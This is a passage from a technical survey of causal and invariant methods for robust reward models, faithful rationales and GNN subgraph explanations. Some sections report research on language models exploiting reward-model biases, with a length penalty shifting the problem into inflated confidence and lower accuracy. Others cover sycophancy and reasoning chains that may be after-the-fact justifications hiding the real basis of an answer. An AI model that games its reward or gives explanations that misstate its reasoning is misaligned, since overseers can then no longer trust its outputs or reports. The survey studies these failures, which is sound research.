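The prior p allows Z_S, but not Z_C, to vary with the surrogate. HSIC, the measure of dependence that SaCRL also uses, penalizes any remaining dependence between Z_C and the surrogate. A small network then computes the reward from the encoder's estimate of Z_C alone, and learns from comparisons in the usual way. The encoder learns its representation without using people's preferences, whereas LaCIM uses the label to help separate its factors.

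In a simulation with a two-valued surrogate, the true and learned versions of Z_C predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. This test is stricter than the correlation score in LaCIM's simulation because it checks both directions, and spurious information in the learned version would make that version harder to predict from the true one.

One of the text experiments concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer. In the training data, Ng and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." before 80% of the preferred answers when the user was right, and before 20% of the rejected answers when the user was wrong. They varied these proportions in the test data.

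In the other experiment, the reward model had to prefer the correct label, "positive" or "negative", for Amazon shoe reviews. Positive training reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test sets varied the strength of this link. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the test sets. CRM is an earlier method that penalizes dependence on the spurious attribute.

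| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on BERT's output | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |

With the agreement phrase, CARD stayed within five points of the accuracy of a reward model trained without the added phrases. The model trained directly on BERT's output was sometimes more than 15 points away.

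Much of the gain on the shoe reviews came with the autoencoder. A reward model that used both Z_C and Z_S had a lowest accuracy of 55%, so discarding Z_S added only five of the 29 points by which CARD beat the direct model. But discarding Z_S also reduced concept bias from 0.42 to 0.15, on a measure where 0 is best.

The sycophancy data also conflict with the theory. If users are right in half the prompts, 80% of the answers with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness is therefore correlated with the phrase, and a representation fully independent of the phrase must lose some information about correctness. The same is true if careful answers are longer and length is the surrogate. The theory's assumption fits better when length is unrelated to quality but people favour long answers anyway.

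### What happens when the answers change

The surrogate corresponds to LaCIM's environment, so short and long answers are like pictures by two photographers. But CARD requires marginal invariance, meaning that Z_C has the same distribution for every value of the surrogate, and LaCIM's causal factor need not satisfy this. CARD also requires someone to name the spurious attribute, while LaCIM only needs to know which environment each example came from.

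Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the named attribute. If length is the surrogate, a confident tone unrelated to length belongs to Z_C, and the reward can still depend on it. The guarantee also covers only the texts in the training data, so it doesn't determine how the encoder handles a kind of answer that the language model starts to write later.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how removing one bias can shift the problem to another. The researchers trained a language model with a penalty on length, and its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). But its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. When they trained it without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

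They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes too much, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof uses the same corrected reward model with four different starting language models. The results on the fixed set are identical, but training ends differently in each case. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to examine answers from the trained language models and measure other spurious features as well as the one they targeted. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to do this.

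Ng and colleagues tested CARD only on fixed sets of answers and did not train a language model with it. Their results show that the reward model performs better when the link between an existing phrase or topic and the label changes, but not whether a language model would find something else to exploit. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had discovered, but this did not prevent further exploitation.

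A correction can also reduce a bias on one fixed set of questions and increase it on another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested removing an internal direction associated with agreement from each of five reward models. In one model, this reduced how often it followed a user's wrong suggestion from 50.0% to 36.2% on a general-knowledge test, but raised the rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on mathematics questions.

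### A rival tested with a language model

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, did train language models with their causal reward model, CausalRM. CausalRM also divides a text's representation into two parts and computes the reward from one, but it needs no surrogate. A decoder must rebuild the original representation from both parts. Another network learns to predict people's preferences from the other, supposedly non-causal part, and the encoder learns to make this prediction fail.

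A language model trained with CausalRM averaged 89.6% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from outside the training data, compared with 83.1% for one trained with a standard reward model and 88.5% for one trained with the best alternative. CausalRM's average score also varied less with answer length than the scores of two methods designed to remove length bias. In a dialogue test with a spurious opening phrase, CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate than a version trained without the phrase. For a standard reward model, the difference was 11.4 points.

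It is less clear why the method works. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the additional network pushes information about length out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs this information, which could therefore end up in the part that determines the reward. Yet removing the additional network made the score more sensitive to length. The identifiability theorem does not explain why the method works, because it assumes a representation that is independent of several environments, and the training method uses no environments. The theorem also relies on much the same condition about sets of hidden values as CARD's theorem.

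### Explaining a score to a person

CARD's representation explains very little about why an answer received its score. The theorem recovers Z_C only as a block, so each learned number may mix accuracy, relevance and tone, and none is labelled. If the separation works, a developer can tell a user that the agreement phrase did not affect the score, but cannot say which qualities of the answer did.

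Even that limited statement needs a direct test. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a test for simulated data that changes an answer's spurious attributes, keeps its essential ones fixed and measures how much the reward changes. Yang and colleagues tested the opposite requirement, that the reward should respond to essential attributes, by replacing the correct final answer in a mathematical solution with a wrong one. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model. This is evidence that the score usually depends on the final answer, but it doesn't show what else the score depends on.

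Other methods try to identify the reasons for a score. *IR³* (2026) breaks the score into a sum of contributions from features that people can inspect. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe in words why one answer scored higher than another. They checked a description by adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the description is correct, the first change should raise the score and the second should lower it.

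He and colleagues also used the explanations to correct biased reward models by creating new training comparisons in which the worse answer showed the suspect behaviour. But in their best result, only about 48% of the descriptions passed both checks.

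## Rationales in text that hold across environments

He and colleagues' method produces descriptions of a reward model after the model has given its score, so someone has to check whether the descriptions are accurate. A select-then-predict model instead produces its explanation before its prediction. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and picks out a few words, called the rationale. A second network, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced this design in 2016. Because the predictor sees only the rationale, many researchers treat the rationale as a guaranteed explanation. For example, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

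If Y is the label and Z the selected words (not LaCIM's non-causal factor), the usual training objective is to

maximize I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

with a limit on how many words the selector may pick and a preference for adjacent ones. H(Y | Z) is the entropy of the label given the words, a measure of how much uncertainty about the label remains. In practice, the two networks train together to minimize classification error.

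### The most informative phrase

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a beer review to show that this objective can select the wrong phrase. The review has separate ratings for smell, taste and other aspects, and the model has to predict the smell rating. Beers that smell good tend to taste good, and the reviewer's overall verdict reflects both, so the sentence about taste or the overall verdict may predict the smell rating as well as the sentence about smell does. The objective picks whichever predicts best in the training data. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such a rationale may still report the model's behaviour faithfully. The fault, as with the map of the grass, is in what the model has learned.

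Their remedy is to require the selected words to satisfy

H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z),

where E is the environment, such as the brand of beer. Once the words are known, learning the brand must not reduce the uncertainty about the rating any further. This is predictive invariance, the aim of IRM, applied to a choice of words.

To enforce it, they train two predictors on the same selected words and give only one of them the environment as an extra input. Let L_i be the average loss of the predictor without the environment and L_e the loss of the one with it. The selector then minimizes

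L_i + λ · max(0, L_i − L_e).

If a sentence about taste is stronger evidence of a good smell for one brand than for another, the predictor that receives the brand can use that difference. Its loss, L_e, then falls below L_i, the loss of the predictor without the brand, and the selector has to select other words to close the gap.

### A binary example

Let X₁ be the sentence about smell, X₂ the overall verdict and X₃ the sentence about taste, each 1 if favourable and 0 if not. X₁ is favourable half the time. The label Y equals X₁ 90% of the time, and X₂ equals Y 90% of the time. X₃ matches X₁ and X₂ when they agree and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when they don't. Each of the three predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, so the usual objective scores X₁ no higher than the other two.

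In another environment, X₁ is 1 in 60% of reviews and nothing else changes. The share of positive labels rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | X₂ = 1) = (0.58 × 0.9) / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) = 0.926.

The table gives the probability that the label matches each part of the review.

| Selected part | Original environment, favourable / unfavourable | New environment, favourable / unfavourable |
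|---|---|---|
| Smell, X₁ | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.900 / 0.900 |
| Overall verdict, X₂ | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.926 / 0.867 |
| Taste, X₃ | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.912 / 0.883 |

Only the smell sentence (X₁) passes, but the margin is narrow. If the two environments are the same size, H(Y | X₁) and H(Y | X₁, E) are both 0.4690 bits, while for the overall verdict (X₂), H(Y | X₂) is 0.4673 and H(Y | X₂, E) is 0.4656. Without the penalty, the overall verdict would be a slightly better choice, and λ has to exceed about 1 for the smell sentence to be better. A standard test would need about 4,000 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.0017-bit gap between the two values for X₂.

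The example also depends on the direction of causation between the smell sentence and the rating. Reviewers may settle on a rating and then write a sentence to match. The sentence would then be an effect of the rating, like the symptom in the hospital example, and it would fail the condition if some brands had more high ratings than others.

### Film and beer reviews

In their first experiment, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to film reviews. The mark agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% of the time in the test data. The standard model selected the mark in 78% of the test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy. The invariant model never selected it and reached 87.1%. A predictor that used only the mark would have scored 20%, so the standard model must have used other selected words too. The researchers chose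 the settings for both methods on reviews where the mark was uninformative, which required knowledge of the shift that a developer might not have.

The beer review experiment compared the selected words with sentences that people had marked as relevant. The F1 score combines the share of selected words that annotators had marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. One of the models tested was a three-player model, which discourages the selector from leaving out informative words. The table gives results in per cent for rationales of 20 words.

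| Rating to predict | Accuracy: standard, three-player, invariant | F1: standard, three-player, invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 77.7, 82.6, 81.3 | 12.3, 14.5, 53.5 |
| Aroma | 78.9, 83.0, 81.9 | 34.3, 35.8, 42.6 |
| Palate | 77.1, 79.8, 80.5 | 21.6, 22.6, 48.0 |

The three-player and invariant models differ by at most 1.3 points in accuracy but by up to 39 points in agreement with annotators. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which sentences a model uses. But F1 measures plausibility, so the table shows that invariance led the selector to sentences that better match the annotators' choices, not that its rationales were more faithful.

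The environments were also artificial. The researchers sorted reviews into environments by how closely a linear formula could predict the target rating from the ratings of other aspects. This sorting depends on the target rating, but their causal graph has no direct link between the environment and the label.

### Toxic language

In *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) applied the method to toxicity classifiers, which often flag harmless tweets because the tweets mention a minority group or use African American English. One version of the model grouped tweets into environments by the type of listed word they contained: inoffensive identity terms, offensive identity terms, other offensive words, or none of these. Another used four dialect groups, which a separate model inferred from the text.

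The table gives the overall F1 score for detecting toxic tweets, followed by the percentage of non-toxic tweets in each group that the model wrongly flagged.

| Method | F1, all tweets | Inoffensive identity terms | Offensive identity terms | Other offensive words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
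| Word types as environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| Dialects as environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

Using word types as environments reduced false alarms for all three types of word but increased them for African American English, which the environments did not represent. Using dialects as environments reduced all four false alarm rates. The improvement for offensive identity terms may mean little, since the reported rates are consistent with a test set of only 14 non-toxic tweets containing those terms. For inoffensive identity terms, the F1 score fell from 90.1 to about 86 even though there were fewer false alarms, so the invariant models must have missed more toxic tweets. Chuang and colleagues also selected the saved version of each invariant model for its low false alarm rate, which favours the method on this measure.

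Some of the rationales explain very little. In three harmless tweets that the ordinary model flagged, the selector picked "keeps", "blame" and "have". When a tweet was clearly harmless, the selector tended to select nothing, and the predictor then answered "non-toxic". An empty rationale can lead to the right answer only if the selector has already detected something about the tweet.

### Correlations that selection creates

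A selector can make a meaningless token predictive even when the token has no link to the label in the data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rationale for a positive beer review is a single full stop.

Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative beer reviews, and "bottle" appears in 60 of each, so the word doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector by chance picks "bottle" in 33 positive reviews and 27 negative ones. Since 55% of the reviews where it picks the word are positive, the predictor starts to associate "bottle" with positive labels. The selector can then reduce the error by picking "bottle" more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones. Eventually it picks "bottle" in all 60 positive reviews that contain it, and "the" in every other review. The predictor labels "bottle"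 positive and "the" negative, and is right in 160 of the 200 cases, even though the rationales contain no opinion about the beer.

Training on several environments may not stop the selector from encoding the label in its choice of words. If the selector can tell positive from negative reviews equally well in each environment, its code has the same meaning everywhere, and H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z) holds. The condition applies to how the words relate to the label once the selector has chosen them, which can differ from how they relate to it in the original reviews.

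To show that the problem occurs in practice, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these words reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same words. But the first predictor's high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews. With about 14 words from each review, it may have memorized the training set, which wouldn't require any code. The predictor trained on full reviews had never seen such fragments, so its 58% may understate how much sentiment they contain.

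Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. In the example, the attacker would pick "bottle" from the negative reviews. Training then pushes the predictor towards 50% for whatever the attacker picks. With 60 positive examples from the selector and 60 from the attacker, the best output for "bottle" is

(60 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) / 120 = 0.75.

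Suppose "delicious" appears in 60 positive reviews but only 10 negative ones. The same calculation gives 65/70, or 0.93. With the remedy, "bottle" is still useful, but the selector can now reduce the error more by picking "delicious".

The attacker usually succeeded against a standard model. With the remedy, it succeeded about half the time, as random guessing would. A successful attack doesn't always reveal a meaningless word, since a negative review can contain real praise for some other aspect of the beer.

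Across nine tests on beer reviews, the remedy raised F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points, averaging 4.4, and never reduced accuracy. On hotel reviews, F1 rose by 4.6 points for location, 13.6 for service and 4.8 for cleanliness. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, though F1 rose in all 12 tests.

These beer reviews came from a version of the data without the strong correlations between ratings. The standard model's F1 for appearance was 72.1 with rationales of about 25 words, compared with 12.3 in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that correlations already in the data can reduce rationale quality much more than those that selection adds.

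### Are the models faithful by construction?

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which introduced a method called FRESH, claims guaranteed faithfulness in its title. The guarantee covers only the predictor. Words the predictor never receives cannot affect its output directly, but they can still affect which words the selector passes on.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample. A hidden classifier reads the whole review. The selector then gives the predictor the first word if the classifier's verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count the words. The model is as accurate as the hidden classifier, but its rationale explains nothing. A more deceptive version selects the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the verdict. These rationales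 would look sensible to a reader, even though the classifier reached its verdict before they were selected.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* uses the sentence "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as an example. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but training on human rationales has taught it not to highlight such words. It instead passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which predicts "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" changes the prediction to "positive". The rationale accurately shows what the predictor used, but it is misleading about the model as a whole because it hides the selector's reliance on "Iran".

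The same paper tested whether real rationales contain such codes. Another network predicted each model's decision from the positions of the selected words, without seeing the words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's model and 54% for FRESH, where guessing would give 50%. On news articles in four categories, the figures were 41% and 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. These results show that the design allows a code, but they don't prove that the predictors used the positions, which can carry information for other reasons, for instance if the verdict tends to come last in negative reviews.

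Zheng and colleagues also replaced single words in film reviews with words of similar meaning. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the rationale changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. In the less stable model, 70% of the changes in selection affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who had seen ten examples matched rationales to the original and altered sentences correctly in 45 of 80 cases, about the rate expected from guessing.

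*Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that checking a rationale by training a new classifier on the selected words can repeat the error, because the new classifier can also learn the code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes scoring a selection by how well the words predict the label in the original data. "Bottle" would then score 50%, since it appears in as many negative reviews as positive ones.

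Another option is to make the prediction from the full text first. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* proposes that the selector then find words from which the same predictor makes the same prediction. The selector can no longer influence the prediction, and the selected words are sufficient for it, but they may not be necessary. A predictor that relied on "Iran" in the full text might make the same prediction from "disappointed" alone.

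### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually explain an answer in their own sentences instead of selecting words. These rationales can also give away the label, for example by ending with "The answer is True." *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an evaluator that ignores such leaks. A small model finds the words that reveal the answer, another model rewrites them to suit each possible answer, and the evaluator treats the rewritten sets as environments for IRM. On yes-or-no questions, adding the answer to a human rationale raised its score only from 0.115 to 0.119. Without these steps, the score rose from 0.121 to 0.673. However, the evaluator measures how much a rationale helps someone answer the question, not whether the model that wrote it relied on it.

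*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a consistent chain of reasoning could be a justification added afterwards, and that observing the chain will not show whether it is. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), Ye, Liu and colleagues try to find out by transferring a rationale to similar problems. Their method, ECI2D, converts the rationale into a program and runs it with the numbers from three problems that have the same structure. For mathematics, it keeps the rationale only if all three answers are correct.

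For example, a shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and sells 2 pens. The calculations 3 × 4 − 2 and 4 + 3 × 2 both give the correct answer, 10. With 5 boxes of 6 pens and 2 sold, the first gives the correct answer, 28, but the second gives 16. A filter that checked only the original answer would keep both.

Ye and colleagues used the surviving rationales as worked examples in prompts. On their hardest mathematics test, whose problems have extra clauses, the language model Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.3% accuracy with these examples, up from 58.1% with examples filtered by the original answer. Adding programs to the examples without the transfer test gave 62.1%, so the transfer test contributed less than half of the gain. Llama-3-8B gained only 0.8 points in total. On problems like those in the training data, both models gained less than a quarter of a point. Requiring success on five similar problems instead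 of three reduced Qwen's accuracy on the hardest test to 56.3%, below the result without any transfer test. Ye and colleagues suggest that the additional problems were less similar, so the transfer test rejected some valid rationales.

They describe transfer as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It is not sufficient because a hidden factor might affect all the similar problems in the same way. But it is necessary only under their definition of a faithful rationale as a procedure that gives the right answer throughout a class of problems. If a model really did calculate 4 + 3 × 2 and reported this, its explanation would be faithful in the usual sense but would still fail the transfer test.

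The test also runs a program instead of changing the rationale and observing the language model's answer. *RFEval* (2026) comes closer to the second approach. It inserts contrary reasoning into a model's output and checks whether the model's later reasoning or its answer changes. It treats such a change as a necessary condition for faithfulness. A model that had memorized the answer 10 and then wrote down 3 × 4 − 2 would pass the transfer test. It would fail RFEval's test if someone inserted a different calculation and neither its later reasoning nor its answer changed.

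## Correct subgraphs that do not make predictions invariant

The connection between faithful explanations and stable predictions can be stated more exactly for models that classify graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Like the select-then-predict models for text, many graph models use one network to select part of the graph and another to predict the label from that part. Even if the selected part causes the label and only the rest of the graph varies between environments, the prediction may not be invariant, because the rest of the graph can still influence it in other ways.

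A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as the properties of an atom. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. After three layers, a node's numbers can reflect those of any node up to three edges away. To classify the whole graph, the network adds up or averages all the nodes' numbers and passes the result to a final classifier.

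In a model that selects a subgraph, a GNN called the detector usually gives each edge a score between 0 and 1. The classifier, another GNN, uses these scores to weight the messages. The highest-scoring edges form the subgraph R that a user sees as the explanation. The rest of the graph is the background.

### Making environments by swapping backgrounds

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced DIR, a way to train such a model on data that has not been divided into environments. In their main test, each graph joins a small motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the label, but in a fraction b of the training graphs, each motif appears with its own matching base. When b is 0.9, a model that recognizes only the base is right 90% of the time.

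DIR creates artificial environments by intervention. It splits each training graph into R and a background, then combines R with backgrounds from other graphs while keeping the label that came with R. If L_s is the average loss when every graph has background s, DIR minimizes

mean of L_s + λ · variance of L_s,

taken over the different backgrounds. The swaps take place among the network's internal representations, so nobody has to rewire the graphs.

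During training, DIR also multiplies the score that R gives each class by a factor between 0 and 1 computed from the background. Suppose R gives "house" a score of 4. A background typical of houses might have a factor of 0.88, which reduces the score to 3.5, while one typical of cranes might have a factor of 0.12, which reduces it to 0.5. If the detector has mistakenly left the motif in the background, the factors can become more extreme, because the motif identifies the label perfectly. Swapping backgrounds then makes the predictions worse, so training pushes the detector to move the motif into R. For a new graph, DIR predicts from R alone.

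The test graphs combined motifs and bases at random and included larger bases. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing among three labels would give about 33%.

| Link between motif and base in training | Ordinary training | IRM | DIR without the variance term | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 47.0 |
| b = 0.5 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| b = 0.7 | 38.9 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 43.4 |
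| b = 0.9 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 39.9 |

DIR did best in every row, but its accuracy was low, and most of its gain came from the swaps rather than the variance term. The comparison with IRM is not very informative, because IRM's environments were random groups of graphs. The link between motif and base would be about the same in each group, so IRM had no variation to detect. DIR's explanations were also poor. Of its five highest-scoring edges, 26% belonged to the motif when there was no spurious link, and 19% when b was 0.9. The best alternative reached 22% and 15%.

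*Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Gui, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LECI, which uses known environments instead. One additional network predicts the environment from R, and another predicts the label from the background. The detector is trained to make both predictions fail. The environment test should keep background edges out of R, and the label test should keep parts of the motif out of the background. The environment test enforces marginal invariance, so it would penalize even a perfect detector if houses were more common in one environment than in another. The label test also needs relaxing when motif and base are correlated, since the base alone then helps predict the label.

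Selecting the right subgraph is still difficult. In *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025) observe that the learned representations often retain spurious components.

### Why the right subgraph is not enough

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that even a perfect detector does not guarantee invariant predictions. They call the selected subgraph R strictly sufficient if no change to the background changes the model's output. Their Proposition 5 states that if R is not strictly sufficient, the prediction is not invariant, even when the detector selects all and only the parts of the graph that stay constant across environments.

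If R is not strictly sufficient, some other background changes the output while R stays the same. The background is the part that depends on the environment, so the output depends on the environment too. This holds only if some environment can produce that other background, because a change that occurs only in a laboratory test would not make the model fail in use.

A soft mask can identify the correct subgraph and still let the background change the prediction. Suppose a model has to decide whether a graph contains a house. The detector gives the six edges of the house a weight of 1 and every background edge a weight of 0.05, so the edges with weights above 0.5 are exactly the house. Each house edge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "house", for a total of 3. In training, the background is a tree with 100 edges, each of which would add 0.2 at full weight and adds 0.01 after masking. This brings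 the total to 4, and the probability of "house" is 98%. In a new environment, the background is a wheel with 400 edges, each of which subtracts 0.01 after masking, so the total is −1 and the probability falls to 27%.

The highlighted subgraph is correct both times, so the explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the edges that reversed the answer. Large changes in size are a realistic concern. In one benchmark that Azzolin and colleagues used, test graphs have bases up to seven times as large as those in training. Ordinary GNNs can also rely on the background. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one network trained on MUTAG, a collection of molecules, stayed accurate when the explained edges had small weights and the background edges had large ones.

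Azzolin and colleagues list four design choices that block such leaks:

- Hard scores give background edges a weight of exactly zero.
- Content features mean that the classifier receives the original node features. The detector's own numbers for a node in the house already contain information about the tree, because message passing has mixed them.
- An explanation readout adds up only the nodes in R at the end.
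- Local aggregation removes any artificial node that exchanges messages with the whole graph.

None of the six models they examined had all four.

These choices concern only the classifier. As in the text models, the part left out can still influence what the detector selects. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, describe a related instability. When they fed a model its own explanation, it often produced a different one, because the new edge weights altered the messages around each edge. On data with known motifs, the scores of motif edges stayed fairly stable, while some irrelevant edges changed a great deal. They therefore lower the score m of an edge whose score changes by Δ between the two passes:

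new score = max(0, (1 − η · Δ) · m),

where η sets the strength of the correction. This improved the explanations without any retraining. But an edge with a stable score can still be spurious, if the model has learned to rely on it.

### A bound on the change under shift

Proposition 5 counts any change in the output as a failure, even from 98.0% to 97.9%. Theorem 1 in the same paper concerns the size of the change. Let p(y | G) be the probability that the model gives the correct label y of a graph G. The theorem states that

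| average p(y | G) in training − average p(y | G) after the shift | ≤ k₁(T + T′) + k₂(F + F′) + (U + U′),

with the right-hand side averaged over the possible invariant subgraphs. Symbols without a prime refer to the training distribution and those with a prime to the new one.

T is the average distance between the edges of R and those of the true invariant subgraph. F is the corresponding distance for node features, such as colour. U is the average change in p(y | G) when the background changes and R stays the same, so it measures a lack of sufficiency. The constants k₁ and k₂ limit how much the prediction can change for a given change in edges or features.

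The proof compares a training graph and a new graph that contain the same house. Predicting from R alone instead of the whole training graph changes the prediction by at most U on average. Correcting the features of R then changes it by at most k₂F, and correcting the edges by at most k₁T. The primed terms bound the same changes for the new graph. After these corrections, the two graphs have the same subgraph, so their predictions agree. In the soft-mask example, R is always correct, so T and F are zero. The probability fell by 0.71, so U and U′ must add up to at least 0.71 if those two graphs are typical.

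The argument requires the invariant subgraphs to be equally common in both distributions, so the bound does not cover a shift from mostly houses to mostly cranes. It also requires U and U′ to involve the same changes to the background, because the proof treats the prediction from R as an average over those changes. In their experiments, however, Azzolin and colleagues replaced each background with one from the same part of the data. In the soft-mask example, replacing one tree with a similar tree, or one wheel with another, would have almost no effect. Sufficiency would therefore appear near-perfect in both measurements, even though the shift from trees to wheels reverses the answer.

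The bound also limits only how much the model's behaviour changes. A model that gives each of the three labels a probability of one third for every graph satisfies it perfectly.

### Evidence from three models

Azzolin and colleagues tested LECI and two other subgraph models, CIGA and GSAT, on three synthetic motif datasets. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, they summed a faithfulness score and a score for how closely R matched the true motif. Higher totals were associated with smaller changes under shift in both the likelihood of the predictions (correlation −0.83) and accuracy (−0.74).

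With only nine points, the 95% interval for the larger correlation would run from about −0.37 to −0.96 even if the points were independent. The only two cases with a clearly small change in likelihood are both from LECI, and they also scored best on both sufficiency and match with the motif. Because the total combines the two qualities, the correlation does not measure how much faithfulness contributes by itself.

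The researchers obtained more direct evidence by adding the design choices each model lacked and measuring accuracy under shift. Their faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows each figure before and after all the changes.

| Data | LECI: accuracy, faithfulness | CIGA: accuracy, faithfulness | GSAT: accuracy, faithfulness |
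|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs | 85 → 79, 58 → 55 | 46 → 47, 38 → 39 | 75 → 64, 58 → 47 |
| Coloured digits | 26 → 75, 48 → 61 | 23 → 23, 36 → 50 | 25 → 17, 48 → 51 |
| Molecules | 71 → 59, 43 → 21 | 69 → 66, 33 → 23 | 70 → 70, 40 → 38 |
| Sentences | 83 → 81, 26 → 16 | 76 → 76, 18 → 15 | 79 → 80, 22 → 17 |

LECI's accuracy on the coloured digits almost tripled, and its faithfulness rose from 48 to 61. The explanation readout alone raised its accuracy to 58%. But across the 12 combinations, accuracy rose in only three and fell in six, while faithfulness rose in only four and fell in eight.

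The digits here are graphs of small image regions. They have five colours in training and new colours at test, whereas IRM's Colored MNIST reverses the link between colour and label. Colour belongs to the digit's own nodes, so selecting the right edges does not remove it. LECI tries to make node features invariant as well, but CIGA and GSAT do not, and neither do nine of the other ten methods that Azzolin and colleagues list. This may be why CIGA and GSAT became more faithful on the digits without becoming more accurate, since a model that relies more strictly on a coloured digit can still rely on its colour.

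The results for molecules and sentences probably have a different cause. An ordinary GNN reached about 70% on molecules and 80% on sentences, close to the subgraph models, and the detectors of LECI and GSAT gave nearly the same score to every edge. It may be that no small subgraph determines the label, in which case forcing a model to use one discards information. In the sentence data, each word's features come from a language model that has already read the whole sentence, so removing the other words from the graph does not remove their influence.

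Hard scores can also disrupt training, because gradient methods have trouble with exact zeros. In a separate test without a shift, hard scores reduced GSAT's accuracy on motifs from 92% to 53%. But they raised another model, RAGE, from 33 to 46 in faithfulness on molecules and from 82% to 84% in accuracy.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Any sufficiency score depends on which changes to the background the tester allows. One measure deletes the whole background, another deletes random edges, and a third inserts the background of another graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if some background reverses the prediction, an explanation can get a perfect score under a set of changes that excludes that background and the worst possible score under a set that includes it. They warn that a bank could choose changes that make its explanations look faithful and not disclose the choice.

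The ranking of models can also change under distribution shift. On one motif dataset, CIGA had the lowest sufficiency of the three models on graphs like the training data (65, compared with 81 for LECI and 78 for GSAT). On shifted graphs, CIGA scored highest under the same types of change, with 85, although its lead over LECI was only two points and its spread was nine. The ranking stayed the same on the coloured digits.

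Some measures of necessity have a more basic fault: they are unaffected by irrelevant edges in the explanation. If only one edge matters, deleting the whole explanation changes the prediction by the same amount whether it contains one irrelevant edge or 99. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges, based on the average size of the graphs in the dataset. If they delete one edge at random, they remove the important one half the time from an explanation of two edges and a tenth of the time from an explanation of ten. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from 30% to 90% of the edges, this measure fell from 54 to 34, while an older measure rose from 18 to 21.

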